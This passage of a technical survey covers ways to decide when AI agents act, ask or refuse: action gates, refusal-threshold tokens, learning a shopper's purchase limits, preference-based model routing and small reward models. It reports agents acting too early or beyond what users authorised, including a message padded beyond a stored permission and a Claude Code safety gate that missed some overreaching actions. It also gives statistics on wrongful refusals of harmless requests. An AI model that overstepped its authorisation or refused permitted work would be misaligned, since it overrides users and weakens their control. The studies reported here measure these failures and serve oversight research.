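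A fixed threshold of 0.5 also worked well across 14 language models for Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* They trained a separate controller network with 1.16 million parameters to decide when an assistant should speak and which files or web pages it should consider, and kept the language model that wrote the suggestions frozen. Adding the controller improved F1 for every model, by 16.7 points on average, and two frozen models with the controller beat versions that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for the task.

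Deciding when to speak accounted for less than half of that improvement. When the assistant kept the selected context and the new prompt but spoke at every event, average F1 fell by only 3.2 points. Scores on this benchmark also depend heavily on the set-up. Without any gate, Qwen3-8B had an F1 of about 26 in this study (15% precision, 99% recall), compared with 73 in the tests by Fu and colleagues. Figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

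### How often assistants act too soon or go too far

A gate is worth building if assistants often act when people don't want them to. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports human judgments of 8,000 responses from ten current models. The models worked in simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet apps, and could search databases and files before deciding whether to help. Twenty annotators judged whether each response, including decisions to do nothing, was acceptable.

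The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave acceptable responses 73% of the time, and the worst, GPT-OSS-20B, 30%. In 2,188 of the 3,575 rejected responses (27% of all responses), the model acted too early or went too far. In only about 3% of all responses, it did nothing when help was warranted.

Restraint made a large difference between otherwise similar models. Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 30% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4%. At the 623 decision points where annotators judged both, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 5.9 percentage points compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash from additional acceptable help, but lost 20.7 by intervening when it should have stayed silent.

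A gate that only decides whether to act can't fix every such mistake. In one scenario, a stored permission allowed a family message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent just those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive. Both models were right to send a message. Among well-timed actions that annotators rejected, 76% of those with outside effects went too far, while 53% of those that were only reminders offered too little help.

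Pei and colleagues designed the scenarios around needs for help, so the 27% figure does not estimate how often assistants overstep in daily life. The annotators also had broadly similar backgrounds, and each response received one verdict. The result is better evidence about the direction of the errors than about their frequency, because the direction was the same for all four types of need and all ten areas of life tested.

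Unwanted interruptions per hour is often the rate that matters to a user, and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends reporting it. Liu and colleagues describe a desktop assistant that checks for opportunities every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. If it spoke wrongly at 1% of checks, it would cause 2.4 unwanted interruptions an hour. *Proactive Service Agents* also warns that a high acceptance rate may come from easy users or persuasive defaults. An assistant can reach 100% acceptance by making one safe offer a week. Acceptance data is also incomplete because it covers only the offers the assistant made.

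*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that Anthropic already uses for its coding agent. A language model checks risky actions in place of the user. A fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Having the model reason about the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%, but the complete gate missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

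User approvals would be a poor guide for tuning a gate that decides whether an agent acts, asks or refuses. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and Anthropic suspects that many click without reading. A rule that always predicts approval would be 97% accurate on these requests but block none of them.

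### Refusal tokens

A threshold can also control how often a model refuses requests. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to begin every reply with a marker for either a refusal or an answer. If the probability of the refusal marker exceeds a threshold T, the software inserts that marker and the model continues with a refusal. Lowering T makes the model refuse more often, without retraining.

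The model has to be trained before the threshold can be set. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations mixed with about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 "contrast" examples, which are harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse. They tested it on 1,000 requests that it should refuse and 379 that it should answer. One version used a single refusal marker, and another used five, each for a different reason for refusing, such as safety, missing information or questions that treat the model as a person.

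| Model and threshold | Wrong refusals of harmless requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No markers | 18.2% | 91.8 |
| Single marker, no threshold | 13.3% | 94.0 |
| Single marker, T = 0.1 | 22.8% | 93.8 |
| Five markers, no threshold | 11.6% | 93.5 |
| Five markers, T = 0.1 for two of them | 11.9% | 94.6 |

With a single marker, lowering the threshold made the model refuse more of the requests it should refuse. For incomplete questions, correct refusals rose from 91% to 95%, but wrong refusals rose from 13% to 23%, so overall F1 fell slightly. Lowering the threshold for only the two weakest categories added far fewer wrong refusals, about one in 379 requests. Correct refusals rose from 85% to 90% in one category and from 86% to 94% in the other. Jain and colleagues chose these thresholds using the same test questions, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

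Changing the training data had more effect than adjusting the threshold. Adding contrast examples to the data for the single-marker model cut wrong refusals from 33% to 13%. Adding the marker to the training data raised F1 by 2.2 points before any threshold adjustment, twice the gain from the best threshold setting. The threshold is better suited to moving along an existing trade-off when different users or products want different refusal rates.

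The marker also doesn't fully determine the reply. After an answer marker, the model refused in 46 of 323 cases. After a refusal marker, it answered in 29 of 1,048 cases, often after a disclaimer, such as saying it has no personal opinions.

Later researchers have looked for ways to detect or change refusals without such markers. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) detects a coming refusal from the first token, without a hand-written list of refusal phrases, so the whole reply doesn't have to be generated. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (October 2026) compares instructions, further training and changes to internal activations as ways to shape refusals in models that process images. It separates refusals based on insufficient evidence from refusals based on safety, much as the five markers do. A single refusal rate doesn't show this difference, and a user may well want more of one kind and less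 of the other.

### Learning one person's limits on automatic purchases

The methods so far use one set of costs or one threshold for many people. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tried to learn where each individual wants a shopping agent to stop and ask. Their paper is the closest published test of the ink-buying example.

Their cases are short cards describing a shopper's history, the current request, a product or hotel room, the return policy, the price relative to the shopper's limit and the availability. Starting from a card on which everything is favourable, the researchers mostly changed one factor at a time:

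- whether the product information settles the shopper's known concern, such as whether shoes run narrow
- whether the shopper can return the item
- how the price compares with the shopper's limit
- whether stock is running out
- how well the item matches the shopper's taste

Fifteen annotators read the cards as if they were the shopper and chose the furthest step they would allow without being consulted: don't buy, confirm first or buy automatically. One annotator judged all 270 cards and the other fourteen judged 60 each, for 1,110 labels in total.

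Even when everything was favourable, people withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 labels. Agreement between people was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed most about items the shopper couldn't return, where most wanted to confirm first, and least about price and taste.

#### Forty labels against eighty configurations

Shimizu and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to each annotator's labels, with the levels of the five factors as features. For the median annotator, a model fitted to 30 to 40 labels correctly predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in 79% of new cases. Individual results ranged from 61% to 93%. Predicting this yes-or-no answer is easier than predicting all three levels.

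The main alternative was to choose a model and prompt. The researchers combined 16 language models with five standing instructions, from "ask me if there is any doubt" to "just buy the best match", giving 80 configurations. They compared the best single configuration for everyone, a configuration chosen for each person, and a logistic regression that starts with other people's weights and adjusts them to the individual's labels.

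| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the person's commonest answer | 68% | 5 |
| Weights learned only from other people | 71% | 46 |
| Best single configuration | 72% | 57 |
| Configuration chosen for each person | 72% | 50 |
| Logistic regression with the person's own labels | 82% | 59 |
| The same, with separate thresholds for fashion and hotels | 78% | 67 |

An accuracy of 79% or 82% is less impressive given that always choosing the person's most common answer scores 68%, but the fit still removes a third or more of that baseline's errors. The F1 scores show that the baseline almost never identifies a purchase the person would allow. In the last two rows, separate thresholds find more of the allowed purchases but make more mistakes overall, so they are the worse choice if an unwanted purchase is much worse than a question.

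The configurations did badly because they mainly changed how often the agent bought anything. When the agent made more of the purchases a person would allow, it also made many that the person wouldn't, and only about half of its automatic purchases were right. Choosing a configuration for each person gave a lower F1 than using one for everybody, because a few dozen labels are too few to choose reliably among 80 options.

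None of the configurations in this comparison saw the person's earlier decisions, so it doesn't rule out that a language model can learn someone's limits. A harder test would put the same 40 labelled cards in the prompt and ask the model to predict the label on the next one. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) uses this approach to predict, from a user's past choices, which personal data an agent may access.

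#### How far the result reaches

The annotators played shoppers using profiles the researchers gave them, and did not spend their own money. People may well be more cautious, or less consistent, with their own purchases. The researchers recruited most of the annotators from their own professional and academic circles. Two annotators were also authors, but both labelled the cards before seeing any results, and leaving them out didn't change the main findings.

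The cards also make the logistic regression's task unusually easy, because its inputs are the five factors that the researchers deliberately varied, already sorted into levels. On a real shopping site, another model would have to read the page and decide whether the information settles the shopper's concern. The seller's reputation or a past bad experience might also matter. In a follow-up test, an unrated seller alone stopped some of the language models from buying.

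People can have stable personal limits even when agreement between them is low. Shimizu and colleagues correctly argue that pure noise could not be predicted from a person's other answers, but nobody judged the same card twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement is stable. The model's result of 79% is close to the best possible if people repeat their own answers 85% of the time, but well short of it if they repeat them 98% of the time.

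The learned limits did not transfer between fashion and hotels. Weights fitted in one domain predicted the three levels correctly only 31% to 32% of the time in the other, compared with 83% to 91% within a domain. But only one annotator, a member of the research team, labelled enough cards for this test. Annotators also allowed automatic purchases 50% of the time for hotels but only 25% for fashion, so part of the failure could come from a shifted threshold rather than different weights. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* found that people's decisions about sharing data did carry over between domains. Spending money is a different decision, so both findings may be right, and a developer would be wise to collect some labels in each new domain.

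More complicated permissions may need a larger model. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) covers requests that depend on one another, such as access to an account and then to a folder inside it. Separate logistic regressions could allow access to the folder while denying access to the account. The paper's neural network prevents such contradictions by design and shares information between related requests.

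#### From fitted weights to written instructions

Shimizu and colleagues also turned each person's fitted weights into a short list of instructions. For each factor, they used a fixed template to write one rule for the level that most reduced the chance of an automatic purchase, such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and another for the level that most increased it. They then added the list to the prompt of each of the 16 language models.

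Without the list, the models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where the annotator had not allowed it. With the list, every model improved, and the range fell to between 11% and 48%. GPT-5-mini's rate dropped from 74% to 20%. But the share of allowed purchases that the models failed to make rose from 15% to 36%. The instructions came from the same cards used to test them, so the experiment measures how well the models follow instructions, not whether the rules fit new purchases.

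A gate outside the model doesn't depend on the model following instructions. In another test, a cheaper model checked only whether the product information settled the shopper's concern, and replaced the purchase with a question if it didn't. This stopped every automatic purchase based on missing or conflicting information. Under the most permissive instruction, it asked 181 questions, compared with 657 if it had always asked. Shimizu and colleagues suggest using such a check for everyone and adding each person's learned limits. For the ink-buying assistant, the shared check would catch a cartridge that may not fit the printer, and the limits learned from the owner's forty or so answers would determine whether to ask about one that does fit.

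## Choosing among models and settings from comparisons

A threshold determines when an assistant acts. The assistant's owner may also want to choose its model, its standing instruction, or a setting such as reply length. The options are then a short list or a small range of numbers, and a system can use the comparisons so far to decide which options to show next. This can save many judgments, but someone has to read the worse answers the system tries along the way.

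### Dueling bandits

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a system chooses repeatedly among options and learns only about the ones it tries. In a *dueling bandit*, it shows two options in each round and learns only which one the person prefers. *Regret* measures what the learning costs. With r for an option's true score, the regret of one round is

r(best option) − ½ [ r(first option shown) + r(second option shown) ]

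Suppose three models have true scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0. A round that shows the first and third has a regret of 0.5, and a round that shows the first and second has a regret of 0.1. Showing the best model twice has no regret, but it provides no information about how the models compare. Finding the best model therefore requires some regret.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a common way to strike this balance. The system draws a set of scores at random, favouring those that fit the comparisons so far, and acts as if they were true. Exploration declines as comparisons accumulate, without a preset schedule. For example, if the system estimates that one model is 1 point ahead of another, the standard-error formula from earlier implies that the weaker model will score higher in roughly 16% of draws after 5 comparisons, 1% after 25 and less than 0.1% after 50.

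### One round of a dueling router

A router sends each request to one of several models. Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback*, treat routing as a dueling bandit in which the best option depends on the request. Before the first round, they give each model a vector (a list of numbers) that describes its strengths. To build these vectors, they train a small text encoder to give similar questions similar vectors. They then average the vectors of five sample questions from each of seven benchmarks, and combine these averages according to the model's score on each benchmark. A model that is good at maths therefore gets a vector close to those of maths questions.

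Each round has four steps:

1. The encoder turns the user's request into a vector.
2. The algorithm makes two Thompson draws, each a full set of weights.
3. For each draw, it multiplies the request's vector by each model's vector, entry by entry, and takes the weighted sum as that model's score. The model with the highest score answers.
4. The user picks the better answer, and the algorithm adds this choice to the record it uses for the next draws.

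The draws also favour weights under which some model would clearly have beaten the other draw's past choices, which stops the algorithm from settling too early. The two draws can pick the same model, so exploration ends once they consistently agree.

In theory, total regret after T requests grows no faster than about d√T, where d is the number of weights. The upper limit on average regret per request therefore halves each time the number of requests quadruples. But the best encoder in the tests produces vectors with 768 entries, and with that many weights d√T is larger than T until T reaches almost 600,000. The guarantee is close to useless for a test of a few hundred requests, so the evidence for the method has to come from its experiments.

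The main test used RouterBench, a collection of 405,000 stored answers from eleven language models. Chiang and colleagues simulated all the preferences instead of collecting them from people. They used the Bradley-Terry model, with each language model's benchmark performance as its true score. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4 scores 0.83 and Mistral 7B scores 0.56. If these scores are used without scaling, the simulated user prefers GPT-4 only 57% of the time, so the feedback is very noisy.

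With the specially trained vectors, total regret grew more slowly over time as the router made fewer poor choices, and it stayed lower than with vectors from OpenAI's general-purpose encoder. In a simpler simulation with 595 questions on five topics, two obvious ways of building the model vectors led to almost no learning. How the developer describes the models seems to matter at least as much as the bandit algorithm.

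The main test favoured the router because its model vectors included each model's benchmark scores, which were also used to generate the simulated preferences. The claim that it needs only 35 sample questions in advance understates the preparation, because someone also had to run every model on the benchmarks to get those scores. In a stricter test, Chiang and colleagues hid one benchmark's scores and introduced its questions only after 300 requests. The trained vectors still did better than OpenAI's, and revealing the hidden scores didn't always help.

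They also tested the router on MixInstruct, where ChatGPT had compared answers from eleven open models. Vicuna, the most successful model, ranked first on only 21% of the examples, so a router had plenty of room to improve on always using the same model. This dataset has no categories, so each model's vector was the average of sample questions that the model had answered best. The method again had lower regret than the version with OpenAI's encoder.

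### Logged preferences and stated weights

Earlier routers learned from existing preference data. RouteLLM, for example, used logged comparisons to predict when a strong, expensive model was worth calling instead of a cheaper one. Training on a log avoids showing users poor answers just to learn from them. But a log contains no comparisons for newly released models, and it covers only the pairs that an earlier system happened to show. A dueling router can collect the missing comparisons, although each one requires two answers and a judgment. The two approaches are easy to combine because logged comparisons can serve as the dueling router's initial data.

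Another kind of router lets the user state how much cost matters. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, use the reward

(1 − v) × quality − v × cost

where v is the weight on cost, and both quality and cost lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one model has a quality of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8, and another has a quality of 0.7 and a cost of 0.1. The expensive model is the better choice when v is below 0.22, and the cheap one is better above that.

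Their router, BaRP, combines a frozen text encoder with two small trained networks. In training, it receives each request with a random v and gets feedback only on the model it chose, as it would in real use. Afterwards, an operator can change v for any request without retraining. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks, three of which were not used in BaRP's training. RouterDC and GraphRouter are earlier routers that need results from every model on every training question.

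| Method | Average score | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest model | 32.5 | $0.05 |
| RouterDC | 56.5 | $0.79 |
| GraphRouter | 60.6 | $0.94 |
| Always the largest model | 68.5 | $3.29 |
| BaRP | 70.8 | $0.47 |

BaRP beat the largest model on average because of two question-answering benchmarks, where it led by 14 and 5 points. On the other six benchmarks, their scores were within 1.3 points of each other. A router can raise quality only where another model beats the one that usually does best. Elsewhere it can only save money. BaRP cost a seventh as much as the largest model, and raising v from 0.2 to 0.8 cut its average cost by another 80%, with a gradual loss of quality.

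Wei and colleagues measured quality with benchmark scores, so the only human preference in the system is v. Few people know whether their own v is 0.2 or 0.3, but it could be estimated from comparisons. If someone who knows both prices picks the cheap model in the example, their v is above 0.22, and their choices at other prices would narrow the range.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

When a developer uses paid judges to pick a model once, regret hardly matters, and the goal is to reach a reliable verdict with as few judgments as possible. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of betting to do this.

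For each pair of models, the method starts with two imaginary stakes of 1, one bet on each model. If people prefer the first model 73% of the time and the bets match that rate, each vote for it multiplies that model's stake by 1.46 and each vote against it multiplies the stake by 0.54. The test stops when either stake reaches 20, which keeps the chance of declaring the wrong winner to at most 5%, even though the method checks after every vote. Closer pairs need more votes. The test would take about 27 votes with a 73% preference and about 600 with a 55% preference.

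A sorting algorithm chooses which pairs of models to compare. Ranking 46 models this way takes at most about 210 matches, though there are 1,035 possible pairs. The method also allows more errors between nearly equal models, where mistakes do little harm and certainty would take many comparisons.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues replayed recorded votes from three datasets. The votes in LMArena and PPE came from people who compared anonymous answers on a public website. Each score in the table is the average share of votes that agree with the ranking. A random order would score 50%.

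| Dataset | Models | Votes used | Agreement | Agreement using all votes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% | 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 75.2% |

The rankings were nearly as good as those from a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes. Because a random order already scores 50%, the loss on LMArena is larger than it looks, at about an eighth of the full fit's improvement over random. That loss is still acceptable given that the method used only a tenth of the votes.

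The method also selects test questions for which a language model predicts that people will clearly prefer one answer. This helped only a little, requiring fewer votes than random selection in 57% to 59% of trials. Choosing the questions with the least predictable outcome did much worse, beating random selection in only 12% to 38% of trials. A question that divides people evenly gives almost no information about which model is better. Most of the savings must therefore come from sorting and stopping early.

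The same procedure works for prompts, because the algorithm treats a fixed model with five different standing instructions as five options. A knockout contest among five instructions has four matches. If the better instruction wins 73% of comparisons in each match, the contest takes about 110 judgments in total. Small changes in wording probably produce much smaller differences. If the better instruction wins only 55% of comparisons, each match takes about 600 judgments, and the contest takes about 2,400.

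Choosing from a long list of prompts is harder still. In the shopping study, each label gave the correct action for a case, so it tested all 80 combinations of model and instruction. Even so, a few dozen labels were too few. A comparison of two replies tests only two combinations, so a knockout among 80 would take more than 2,000 judgments at 27 per match. Fewer would be needed if the combinations shared features that let a result for one inform the estimates for others.

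### Tuning settings with a Gaussian process

Adjustable settings do share information in this way. If someone prefers 200-word replies to 400-word replies, they probably also prefer 210 words to 390. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation* uses this by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar values. The model estimates the values of untried inputs and how uncertain each estimate is.

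González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, apply the Gaussian process to pairs of settings. For settings x and x′, it estimates the difference in score, f(x, x′), and the likelihood of each comparison is the familiar logistic function:

P(x preferred to x′) = σ( f(x, x′) )

The method then rates each setting by its average chance of beating each of the others. The setting with the highest rating is the current best guess.

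The method chooses the next pair in two steps. First, it draws one plausible version of f at random and picks the setting with the highest rating under it, as in Thompson sampling. It then picks the opponent for which the probability of winning is most uncertain. This uncertainty shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Picking the least predictable duel would be different, because two equally good settings always produce a coin flip, even after people have compared them so often that there is nothing left to learn.

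González and colleagues tested the method on four standard mathematical functions, one with a single setting and three with two. They simulated the duels and repeated each test 20 times. With a limit of 200 duels, the two-step rule was consistently the best of the methods they tried. On one of the two-setting functions, a bandit algorithm that treated about 900 combinations of settings as unrelated options took around 4,000 duels to get close to the same result, because it had to try every combination at least once before it could improve.

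With short video clips like those in the study by Christiano and colleagues, 200 comparisons would take 10 to 17 minutes. With long replies, each comparison might take a minute, so 200 would take more than three hours. That is a lot to ask of one person, but a company could easily spread the work over many users.

González and colleagues describe Eric Brochu's 2010 thesis, in which a user, rather than a simulated judge, decided the duels to find good parameters for graphics and animation. In their simulations, Brochu's rule for choosing pairs performed poorly, partly because it too strongly favoured testing settings that already looked good.

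### Why more settings make it harder

If each setting has ten levels, two settings give 100 combinations and ten settings give ten billion. With many settings, most combinations are far from any that people have compared, so assuming that similar settings have similar scores no longer helps much. Modelling pairs also doubles the number of inputs, so ten settings require twenty inputs. González and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method.

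Computation is another limit. The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, so an update with 4,000 comparisons takes 8,000 times as long as one with 200. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) ran preferential Bayesian optimisation for up to ten hours on a deliberately difficult test function. With two settings, it completed about 850 simulated comparisons. With ten, it ran out of memory after 650, and with fifty it was infeasible.

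Some of this may be due to the software. A table of covariances among 650 comparisons needs only about 3 megabytes, so something else, such as the search for the next pair, probably used up the memory. Neither limit matters to someone with two settings and 200 comparisons. The shortage of comparisons is the more basic problem, because people won't answer more questions just because the software is faster.

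Cercola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural reward model and estimated uncertainty only for its last layer. This version completed all 4,000 comparisons with ten settings and was still improving after ten hours with fifty settings. It uses much less computation, but 4,000 comparisons is not a small amount of feedback.

They also used it to choose which pairs of chatbot replies to label. With 1,400 labelled pairs, the reward model was right about 60% of the time, compared with 56% when it learned from random pairs. With 3,500 pairs, the figures were 63.5% and 55%. This was a single run, and the random-pair model did slightly worse than it had with less data, so part of the gap is probably noise. Another reward model provided the labels, and human judges would presumably be less consistent. Cercola and colleagues also note that active selection made results worse in some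 tasks when Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which several reward models disagreed.

### The GPT-5 router

The largest known test of learned routing was in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the GPT-5 router chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It was continually trained on users' model switches, "preference rates for responses" and measured correctness. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of routing dated from around 2018 and that outsiders couldn't rule out a router in GPT-4.

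After GPT-5 launched, use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures come from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. They are good evidence that few people choose a reasoning model by hand and that a default can change what people use, but they don't show that users preferred the answers.

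Four months later, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free and Go users. In its release note of 11 December 2025, it presented the change as giving users more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). OpenAI also told WIRED that, judging by their feedback, these users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder adds two other explanations. Reasoning models cost OpenAI more to run, and an unnamed source said that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning can take minutes. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which fits the cost explanation but would also make sense if paying users ask harder questions.

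OpenAI has not published the router's design, so outsiders can't tell whether it tried options to learn from the results, as a bandit algorithm does, or how it weighted its three signals. Its removal is therefore weak evidence against learning to route from comparisons. The removal does suggest that the feedback may not have fully captured waiting time. When people compare two finished answers side by side, their choice doesn't reflect how long each answer took, so a router trained on such choices would send too many questions to the slow model unless another signal accounted for the wait. Users could show impatience by switching models, but only if they knew they could switch.

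Since then, OpenAI has given much of the choice back to users. Its *ChatGPT release notes* describe automatic switching as an optional setting for paying users from March 2026. In June, Plus and Pro users got a simpler menu of "Instant", "Medium" and "High", with a switch that lets Instant move up to Medium when a question needs more reasoning. The model also depends on the subscription: when GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT in October 2026, Plus and Pro users got a version called Sol, and free and Go users got one called Luna.

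OpenAI still uses preference signals to tune how long its models think. In January 2026 it shortened the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 because it had seen that users preferred faster responses, and in February it made another small cut after further testing. The January change also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, which people choose to make the model think for longer. OpenAI restored it on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

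## Fitting a few reward weights on frozen features

A setting such as reply length shifts every answer in the same way. A fitted reward can instead score each draft separately, so that software can keep the one a user is most likely to prefer. The simplest such reward is a weighted sum of *frozen features*, which are numbers that a fixed model computes from the prompt x and the reply y:

r(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + ... + w_d f_d(x, y)

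Fitting changes only the d weights, using the logistic regression described earlier.

Suppose two features measure brevity and detail, each in standard deviations from the average. A short draft scores 1 for brevity and −1 for detail, and a long draft scores −0.5 and 1.5. For a user with weights of 1 on brevity and 0.5 on detail, the short draft's reward is 0.5 and the long draft's is 0.25, so the model predicts that they will pick the short draft 56% of the time. For a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.9, the short draft's reward is −0.6 and the long draft's is 1.2, so the model predicts that they will pick the long draft 86% of the time.

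No choice of weights can express a preference that the features miss, so much depends on where the features come from.

### Qualities scored by a language model

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, such as whether it is factually correct, easy to read or too long. They added the reply's length as a fourteenth feature, put the features on a common scale and fitted 14 weights to people's comparisons. They call the result a compositional preference model.

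They built one version with ratings from GPT-3.5 and another with ratings from Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL as an ordinary reward model on the same data. A smaller model then wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and they used each reward to pick one. Another language model, Claude 2, compared each pick with a random reply from the same 16. The table shows how often the pick won.

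| Reward | Assistant conversations | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| 14 weights, ratings from GPT-3.5 | 81% | 67% |
| 14 weights, ratings from Flan-T5-XL | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | 59% | 56% |
| Earlier reward models trained on much larger datasets | 83% | 62% |

The 14 weights clearly beat the fine-tuned model on assistant conversations. On Reddit questions, the two Flan-T5-XL versions were too close to tell apart, given standard errors of about 4 points. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single trial, and no human raters judged the replies.

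The fitted weights also contributed less than they appear to in the table. In a follow-up test, ranking replies by Flan-T5-XL's helpfulness rating alone gave a 71% win rate. With only one feature, the size of its weight doesn't affect the ranking, so this result depended very little on the human comparisons. The best six features gave a 75% win rate and all 14 gave 74%, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the advantage over the fine-tuned model therefore came from the language model's existing ability to judge helpfulness.

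The weights are easy to misinterpret. Readability has a weight of +0.18 with GPT-3.5's ratings and −0.12 with Flan-T5-XL's, although both fits used the same comparisons. Many of the 13 qualities overlap, so each weight reflects only what a quality adds once the others are in the sum. A negative weight on readability is therefore not good evidence that people dislike readable answers.

Fitting 14 weights takes almost no computation, whereas fine-tuning the ordinary reward model took up to 12 hours on a GPU. Most of the computation goes into the ratings. Each reply needs 13 ratings, so rating both replies in 10,000 comparisons takes 260,000 calls to the language model, and choosing among 16 drafts takes 208 calls per answer. However, the method needs little preference data. When Go and colleagues fitted two models to separate sets of comparisons, the models gave consistent scores once each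 set had more than about 500 comparisons. Pairs of fine-tuned models were much less consistent, especially with little data.

### Embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model computes internally to represent a text. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on embeddings of 2,048 numbers from Gemma 2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters. With 10,000 training examples, a small neural network took 28 seconds to train on an ordinary processor, and a set of decision trees took 8 seconds. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B itself took 79 minutes on a GPU, even with a low-compute form of fine-tuning.

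The small network has just under 600,000 parameters, so it needs little computation, but it fits far more than a few weights. The linear heads described earlier apply the same idea with only a weighted sum.

Sun and colleagues used another reward model in place of human judges. On prompts that test harmlessness, the small models did as well as the fine-tuned one. On prompts that test helpfulness, the fine-tuned model was better, and its lead grew with more labels and with more accurate labels. The small models did as well or better when there were few comparisons or when 40% to 45% of the labels were wrong. One would expect this from the trade-off between estimation error and approximation error.

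Scoring many drafts also takes much less compute with embeddings. In one test design, scoring 6 million replies with a 2-billion-parameter reward model would take more than 100 GPU-hours, while scoring a million stored embeddings takes about a minute. If the model that wrote a reply also supplies its embedding, no extra computation is needed to produce it. That saving did not fully apply in these tests, because Gemma 2B also supplied the embeddings for replies by two other models.

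Another way to reduce the compute needed for scoring is to fine-tune a much smaller reward model. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained separate 400-million-parameter models for different subjects. On RewardBench, they matched a 70-billion-parameter model on reasoning (both 91%) and came close on safety (89% against 93%), but did much worse on chat (79% against 90%). These small models compare two replies and pick one, so they can't score a single draft.

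### Sparse autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can often match these directions to recognisable concepts. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selected 128 directions active more often in preferred replies and 128 active more often in rejected ones. It measured how strongly each reply's embedding points along these 256 directions, and trained a network with one hidden layer to turn the measurements into a score.

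That network has about 130,000 parameters, less than 1% of the number trained in the competing reward models. The method needs no fine-tuning of the language model, but it needs a sparse autoencoder for that model, and Liu and colleagues used ones already published by other researchers. They trained each reward model on 1,000 labelled examples. SparseRM was the most accurate on truthfulness, and it beat most of the fine-tuned reward models on two safety datasets. A thousand labels is very little for fine-tuning, so the comparison favours small models.

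The sparse directions themselves made only a small difference, as the accuracy of the same kind of head with other inputs shows:

| Input from Gemma 2 9B | General safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Whole embedding | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions lost at most 2.9 points, and the whole embedding did as well as the selected directions, so most of the signal is already in the frozen embedding. Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions work better on text unlike the training data. When they used the rewards to filter training pairs for DPO, final scores were 0.3 to 1.2 points higher with the selected directions than with the whole embedding. With about 1,000 test examples, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

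These tasks also have fairly clear right answers, which explains why every input reached about 90%. Reward models are much worse at predicting what people like, and this experiment gives no evidence that 1,000 labels would be enough for that.

### Keeping the best of n drafts

A fitted reward changes behaviour through best-of-n selection, where the model writes n drafts and the user sees only the one that scores highest. New weights take effect with the next answer, and users with different weights can receive different drafts from the same batch.

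Each extra draft adds less as n grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the best draft is on average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 2.3 for n = 64. Each of these steps requires four times as many drafts as the one before. Generating the drafts in parallel spares the user from waiting n times as long, but it doesn't reduce the total compute.

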